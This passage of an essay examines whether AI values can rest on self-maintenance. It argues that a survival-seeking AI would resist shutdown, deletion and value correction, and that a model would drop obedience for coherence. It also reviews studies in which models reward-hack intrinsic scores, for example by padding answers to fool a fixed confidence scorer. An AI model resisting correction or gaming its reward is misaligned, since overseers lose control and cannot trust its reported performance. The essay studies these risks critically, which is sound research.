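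This explains well why a key matters to an agent that wants more control. It also meets much of Jennings's second condition, because the agent's valuations change with its experience and knowledge. But the rule that more empowerment is better stays the same, and the agent can't question it. In Kahl's terms, the rule is a part of ℒ that the agent can't operate on. Ringstrom and Schrater ask why rewards should matter, and we can ask the same about empowerment. They could answer that the agent needs control to survive and to do anything else, but that supports empowerment only as a means.

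Deriving value from "the agent's own structure" also assumes that we know what that structure is. Wolpert and Korbel argue in *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) that many physical systems can count as performing infinitely many computations, depending on how someone maps their states to variables. This may matter little for a machine, since its designers know which map they used, but the map then comes from the designers rather than from the machine itself.

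### Tumours, tyrannies and the off-switch

A tumour also maintains itself. It gets the body to grow new blood vessels that feed it, and it evades the immune system. If self-maintenance creates norms, it creates norms for tumours, and an effective cancer drug is bad by those norms.

The same problem arises for tyrannies. Suppose a secret police force has a file on every citizen, and the regime has a 95% chance of lasting another year. Shuffling the files, so that each name is attached to another person's record, would cut that chance to 60%. If viability is measured by the probability of survival, the files are worth 35 percentage points to the regime. A hospital's medical records might be worth the same amount to the hospital.

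One cancer has spread from dog to dog for thousands of years, long outliving the animal it started in. Some tyrannies have lasted for generations, and lasting longer made them worse. So a defender can't dismiss all tumours and tyrannies as systems that fail to maintain themselves for long, even though tumours usually kill the body they depend on and tyrannies provoke revolts.

The better reply is that the organisational account explains what is good *for* a system, as water is good for a weed, and was never meant to show that tumours are good. This is a fair defence of the account as biology, but it gives up the claim an AI needs, that what helps a system to continue is good. That claim follows only if the system ought to continue, and we usually decide that by other values. Surgeons remove tumours because they value the patient. Even Heylighen doesn't recommend survival as a moral standard.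 He says that natural selection promotes selfishness, traces the struggles of kings and dictators to an instinct for dominance, and considers it fortunate that AI lacks such drives.

Some researchers nevertheless hope that giving an AI a stake in its own survival would improve it. Kelkar (2021) suggests in *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents* that the struggle to postpone death helps to drive human creativity, hard work and morality, and doubts whether artificial agents would acquire these without an overall aim of preserving themselves. But people also grow up depending on one another, and have similar needs and lifespans. An AI that could copy itself and needed only electricity might learn very different lessons from trying to survive.

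It would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Ringstrom says his agent will "seek freedom", avoid internal death-states and act in advance to preserve itself. If shutdown counts as a death-state, the agent should disable the switch by its own standard.

Many other AIs might resist shutdown too, since an AI can rarely pursue its goal while it is off. But an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could accept shutdown if a better paperclip machine would replace it. An AI whose standard was its own survival would not accept shutdown, however good its replacement.

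Designers could reduce the problem by defining survival to include existing as a stored copy. The AI would then have little reason to resist a temporary shutdown, but it would still have reason to resist deletion. It would also have reason to resist any change to its values that made it care less about surviving, including one that people wanted because they had found a mistake in its standard.

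## What happens when AI models grade their own output?

Survival is hard to study as a standard for language models, which don't have to do anything to keep existing. But researchers have run many experiments in which a language model learns from scores it computes from its own output. Most use mathematics problems with known answers. The model never sees the answers during training, so researchers can use them to check whether a higher score still means better work.

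### Training without an answer key

With an answer key, researchers can train a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program rewards the correct ones, and the training algorithm makes those more likely in future. To do without the key, researchers use an *intrinsic reward*, a training signal computed from the learner's own states or outputs. It can come from any of these sources:

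- *Confidence*: a language model writes in tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. *Self-certainty* measures how far these probabilities are, on average, from an even spread. If there were only two possible tokens, probabilities of 50% and 50% would score 0 bits, and 90% and 10% would score about 0.74.
- *Low entropy*: the reward is minus the average entropy of the next token. The even split earns −1 and the uneven one about −0.47.
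- *Agreement*: the model answers the same problem many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. Researchers call this majority voting, even when the most common answer has less than half the votes.
- *Written verdicts*: the model reads its own answer and writes a score for it, such as 4 out of 5. Weizhe Yuan and colleagues trained a model on such scores in 2024.

Confidence, entropy and agreement are structural measures because an AI can compute them without a definition of a good answer. A written verdict is not purely structural, since the model's standard for a good answer comes from human writing and its instructions.

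It is reasonable to expect a model's repeated answers to agree more often when they are correct. A problem usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model that reasons well most of the time will tend to repeat the right one.

### When the usual answer is wrong

Suppose a woman drives to a town at 30 miles an hour and returns along the same road at 60. Her average speed is 40, because the slow leg takes twice as long, but it is tempting to average the two speeds and say 45. If a model answers 45 six times in ten and 40 the other four, training it on the majority answer would reinforce its mistake.

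1. The model writes ten answers, of which six are 45 and four are 40.
2. The most common answer is 45, so each 45 earns 1 and each 40 earns 0. The average reward is 0.6.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average. It scores each 45 at +0.4 and each 40 at −0.6, and adjusts the model to say 45 more often.
4. After enough rounds the model always says 45. Every answer then earns 1, none is better than average, and the learning stops.

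The reward has risen from 0.6 to 1 while accuracy has fallen from 40% to zero. With an answer key, each answer of 40 would have scored +0.6 and each answer of 45 would have scored −0.4.

Asking for more answers would make the mistake more likely. With five answers, 45 wins the vote about 68% of the time, and with 51 answers it wins about 93% of the time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states that, in general, this reward pushes the model's most likely answer towards certainty even if it is wrong. The same process would have helped a model that gave the correct answer, 40, six times in ten.

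### How long the gains lasted

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 7,500 mathematics problems with self-certainty as its only reward. They compared it with copies that learned from correct answers or from majority voting. The table gives the share of test problems each version solved.

| Reward during training | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) |
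|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Models rewarded for self-certainty did nearly as well on mathematics as models rewarded for matching an answer key, and they did better on code, which none of the models had trained on. Zhao and colleagues suggest that rewarding confidence throughout an answer makes the model more likely to explain its reasoning to itself.

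Part of the gain may come from writing more readable answers. A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved only 0.2% of the school problems before training because it mostly wrote repetitive nonsense. After training on its own confidence, it solved 71.1%. Since the reward contained no arithmetic, the model probably learned to write a readable answer rather than learning that much arithmetic.

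Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, separated improvements in formatting from improvements in mathematics. They trained models on self-certainty and on two kinds of entropy, using the same 7,500 problems. Scores generally rose for about 20 training steps, or some 2,500 problems, and then fell, sometimes to below where they had started. For Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers also counted correct MATH500 answers regardless of whether they were in the required format. The model got 291 right before training, 289 after 20 steps and 235 after 40. Over the first 20 steps, the number of correct answers in the required format rose from 260 to 288. The early gain therefore came from better formatting, while the model's mathematics did not improve and later declined.

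The models also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark where a model revises its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training first reduced the models' indecision and then made them overconfident. Models already trained to follow instructions improved little. A version of Qwen with extra training in mathematics was an exception and kept improving throughout.

Majority voting worked for longer in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), where a mathematics model called Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each problem. At its best, the model solved about twice as many test problems as it had before training. On two of the three training sets, it matched a copy trained with the answer key. On the third, a harder set of about 17,000 competition problems called DAPO, its performance peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training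 steps at about 75% of that copy's final performance, and then collapsed.

Shafayat and colleagues found that the collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Its reward shot up when it collapsed, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself and so earns the maximum reward under majority voting. The majority vote had tracked correctness well enough to double the model's score, but maximising agreement then destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics.

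Several remedies delayed or prevented the collapse. Stopping early worked, but the researchers needed correct answers to 1% of the problems to know when to stop. Training only on the easiest third of the problems, identified by how consistent the model's answers were, kept performance up through three passes over the data. *Co-rewarding* (2025) checks a model's answers to a question against its answers to a rephrased version. This kept voting accuracy stable on three Qwen models, while accuracy fell sharply with ordinary voting. Rephrasing makes it harder for a model to exploit a quirk of wording, but a model that answered every question with the same number would still pass the check.

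Another remedy is to grade with the original model instead of the one being trained, which worked for voting but failed for confidence. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem, kept those labels fixed, and got stable training. Zhao and colleagues used a fixed copy of the original model to score confidence, but after about 100 steps the model being trained learned to exploit the scorer by adding a second, already solved problem to the end of each answer. This raised its average confidence score while its accuracy collapsed. Fixed labels were probably harder to exploit because they reward only one final answer per problem, while a fixed scorer grades any text the model writes.

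### Why wrong votes can still help

Researchers in 2026 have mostly studied when intrinsic rewards help. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all intrinsic rewards *sharpen* the model, making it more likely to do what it already tended to do. This helps if the model tends to be right when it is confident. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell with every method, and when it fell depended more on what the model already knew than on engineering choices. They still recommend intrinsic rewards for small, specialised sets of problems, where collapse is less likely. They also suggest using the number of training steps before collapse to quickly forecast how much a model would gain from training with an answer key.

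In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of models and subjects. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting helped only the Qwen models with extra mathematical training. On science questions, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps.

Meta's Llama models did badly at first. Rahman and colleagues got a small Llama model to benefit from majority voting by first training it on written-out reasoning, and it did better still if it had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. But they had selected the 43,500 reasoning examples for having correct final answers, so the later training, which used no answer key, still depended partly on the one used earlier.

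A vote only returns an answer that the model already favours, so it is still puzzling that voting can teach the model anything. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), an October preprint, offers an explanation. A training step combines the updates from many problems, 256 in the paper's main experiment, and applies them to parameters that all the problems share. A wrong label on the driving problem would account for less than 1% of the change in how the model answers that problem, and the other problems would account for the rest.

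The effect of wrong labels therefore depends on whether they push the model in the same direction. If 100 errors each push it one unit, they add up to 100 units when they all push the same way, but only about 10 when their directions are unrelated, because most of the effect cancels.

Wilson and colleagues tested how errors in the answer key affect training by adding errors deliberately. They compared the direction of the resulting training step with the one from the true key, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, after correcting for sampling noise. When they reversed 20% of the rewards at random, the similarity stayed at about 1. When they reversed the same share by a rule based on answer length, the similarity fell to 0.29, and at 31% it was slightly negative. Majority voting scored about 1, so its errors behaved like random ones. In the first batch of one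 run, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the training step still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

This explains well why the early gains are real, at least for voting. It also gives reason to expect trouble when a model's errors all push the same way, as they would if it averaged speeds wrongly in every problem about journeys. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, for 20 steps, and voting helped less than the answer key did. The share of MATH-500 problems on which the model's most common answer was right rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with the key. Small errors also built up across steps slightly faster than they would by chance.

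The work to October 2026 therefore supports using majority voting for short training runs on problems that a model mostly gets right. None of these experiments found an intrinsic reward that can safely be maximised indefinitely.

### Proofs, programs and cheap checks

A model doesn't need to rely on its own opinion if something outside it can easily check its work. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. He et al. report that when training relied on answers being easier to check than to find, performance kept improving without the collapse that intrinsic rewards produced.

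Formal proofs are the clearest case of output that can be checked without relying on a model's judgment. In a language such as Lean, a small program checks each step of a proof against fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on how confident the model is or how many copies of it agree. Computer code is nearly as good, because it can be run and tested, but tests are easier to cheat. If a sorting program is tested on only three lists, a model can pass by storing the three sorted lists in the program instead of learning to sort.

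These checks come closer than any of the earlier proposals to a standard that doesn't depend on a view about what is good. But they only show whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests, not whether either is worth having. Lean will accept both a proof that 7,919 + 1 = 7,920 and a proof of a famous conjecture. A model that chose its own theorems and earned a point for each accepted proof could score highly by proving many sums like the first one. People avoid this by choosing the theorems themselves, and they choose ones they find interesting or useful.

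### Work that has no answer key

Often the only way to check the quality of an essay, a design or a research direction is for somebody to judge it. A model that judges its own work may show *self-preference*, the tendency to rate its own output above equally good work by others. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models including GPT-4 tended to score their own news summaries higher than others that human raters considered just as good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing, self-preference grew as recognition improved.

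Those models are now several generations old, so the size of the effect may have changed. A model may also prefer its own work because that work really is better. Researchers can check this only by comparing the model's judgments with another standard, such as the answer key in mathematics or the human judgments they used for summaries.

Model judges can also have biases unrelated to authorship. Wilson and colleagues rewarded answers with scores from a separate model trained to rate responses. That model gave higher scores to certain kinds of response on every problem, which turned the training slightly away from the direction of the correct answers (0.98 on their scale). Larger batches would not remove this deviation.

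Other evidence is more favourable. Addis, Attanasi and Di Bartolomeo (2026) compared ChatGPT's ratings of creative work with those of expert judges. The work came from people in cultural and creative industries and included drawings and responses to verbal and mathematical tasks. ChatGPT was about as consistent as the experts, and replacing one of them with it did not make the panel less reliable. It also gave higher scores on average, and its scores varied less.

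Addis and colleagues suggest that the higher scores may reflect a more inclusive attitude, but they could equally reflect leniency. Leniency matters more in some uses than others. Suppose experts give three designs 3, 5 and 7 out of 10, and a model gives them 7, 8 and 9. The two agree about the order, so the model could pick the winner of a competition. But if a company develops every design that scores at least 6, the experts would approve one and the model all three. The experiment used work by humans, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT would rate its own work, or what would happen if another model were trained to get high scores from it.

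A computer can check only some parts of scientific research. For example, an AI agent can see whether its code runs, but it has to judge for itself whether an experiment answers the question.

Suppose a company uses its own models to estimate how much of its research they led, and the estimate rises from 2% to 20% in six months. Self-preference alone would not easily explain the rise. If the models always doubled their true share, the real figures would be 1% and 10%, still a tenfold increase. But the trend would be misleading if, over those months, the models had started rating themselves more generously or had become better at making their work sound impressive. To check, the company could ask people who hadn't seen the models' estimates to judge how much the models led in a random sample of the research. Even an accurate estimate of who led the research would not measure how good it was.

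### Can an AI tell whether ideas hang together?

People have made progress in many subjects without an answer key. Byrnes, who disagreed with Cannell about whether people want options or fun, thinks this depends on a general ability he calls discernment. In his account, open-ended progress needs a source of new ideas, a way to select the good ones, and a way to build on them. People do the selecting with discernment, which is the ability to notice whether ideas fit together and make sense, in any subject from economics to philosophy.

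Byrnes's main evidence is human history. People today have much the same brains as people 100,000 years ago, who made stone tools. Their descendants invented science and nuclear weapons without any outside intelligence to supply better brains or training data. When a person realises that a belief makes no sense, she can drop it for good, and scientists in a healthy field remove mistakes from the next edition of the textbook. Writing in early 2025, Byrnes argued that the AI models then publicly available could not do this to any significant degree. Training could permanently change what they knew, but people had to arrange it.

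If discernment depended only on structure, an AI might improve its ideas indefinitely without relying on anyone else's judgement. Part of it does look structural. An AI doesn't need values to detect that two of its beliefs contradict each other, or that one theory explains a hundred observations that previously needed a hundred separate assumptions.

But this leaves many sets of ideas to choose from. One reader of Byrnes's account pointed to religions, which have developed in incompatible directions for thousands of years. Each makes sense to many thoughtful followers, yet the best predictor of a person's religion is the one she was born into. Conspiracy theories can also be very coherent, because their believers treat missing evidence as part of the plot. Majority voting crudely tested whether a model's answers fitted together, and the collapsed model passed perfectly.

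A defender of Byrnes can fairly reply that a vote over final answers is very different from careful thought about whether an argument works. A better test of coherence would probably be much harder to fool. But human discernment has also had a lot of outside help from collapsed bridges, failed experiments and rivals who point out mistakes, so it is hard to know how well people would have done by reflection alone.

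Present language models learn which ideas are sound or interesting largely from human writing, and this includes the model that OMNI used to pick out interesting tasks. I would therefore count their discernment as learned human judgement, with some structural checks mixed in. A future AI might learn to judge facts for itself by making predictions and seeing which ones failed. That judgement could owe little to human values, because it would be tested against the world. But no comparable experiment would show whether a painless death is better than a long life in pain, and making its existing standards coherent would help only if some of them were already good.

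Byrnes doesn't expect discernment to make an AI good either. He worries that an AI which keeps revising its ideas may abandon the motives its developers gave it. Suppose developers train an AI to obey people, and it later decides that its reasons for obeying don't fit with its other beliefs. It could make its ideas more coherent by no longer obeying.
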